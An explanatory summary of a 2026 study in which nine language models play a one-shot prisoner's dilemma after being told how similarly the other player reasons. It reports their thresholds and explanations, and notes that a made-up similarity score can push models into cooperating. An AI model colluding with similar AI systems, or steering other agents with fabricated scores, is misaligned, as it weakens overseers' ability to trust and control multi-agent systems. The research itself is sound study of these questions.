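*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models cooperate more when told that the other player resembles them. Nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, under instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers told each model how similarly the two players reason, as a score from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled ten decisions at each of eleven scores.

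The models could not run or inspect each other, so the experiment is relevant only to cooperation based on correlation. In the researchers' theory, the score is the chance that the other player would switch to cooperating along with this one. This makes the score equivalent to r, and the theory predicts cooperation when it is above c/b, or 50 percent.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When given similarity scores, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Some of their caution may come from how they read the score. In a few of the written explanations, the models took it as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. On that reading,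 r is twice the score minus 1, and the threshold is 75 percent.

The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to give the causal argument that the other player decides separately. At a score of 80 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time, but it went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

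When Kundu and colleagues raised b enough to lower the predicted threshold to between 10 and 20 percent, three of the models that had responded to similarity cooperated almost every time at scores of 10 to 30 percent. Their explanations mentioned their own points and, at high scores, superrational reasoning, but seldom the good of both players. This suggests that their choices followed something like the rule r·b > c and weren't just due to kindness. The models had much more difficulty cooperating in a three-player game, although the theory gives the same threshold of 50 percent.

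The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. In one version, the researchers told them the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such a score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Someone could therefore get models like these to cooperate by making up a score.

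The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing how the models answered existing tests. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions led to about 72 percent of the possible gain over mutual defection. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, led to less than 2 percent. But when the models read each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam and rated the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved 62 percent of the possible gain.

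These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more discerning. Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably, which would make an accurate estimate of r more important. A can't set B an exam, so it would have to estimate r from its own judgement of how alike they are, as the models did in their ratings.
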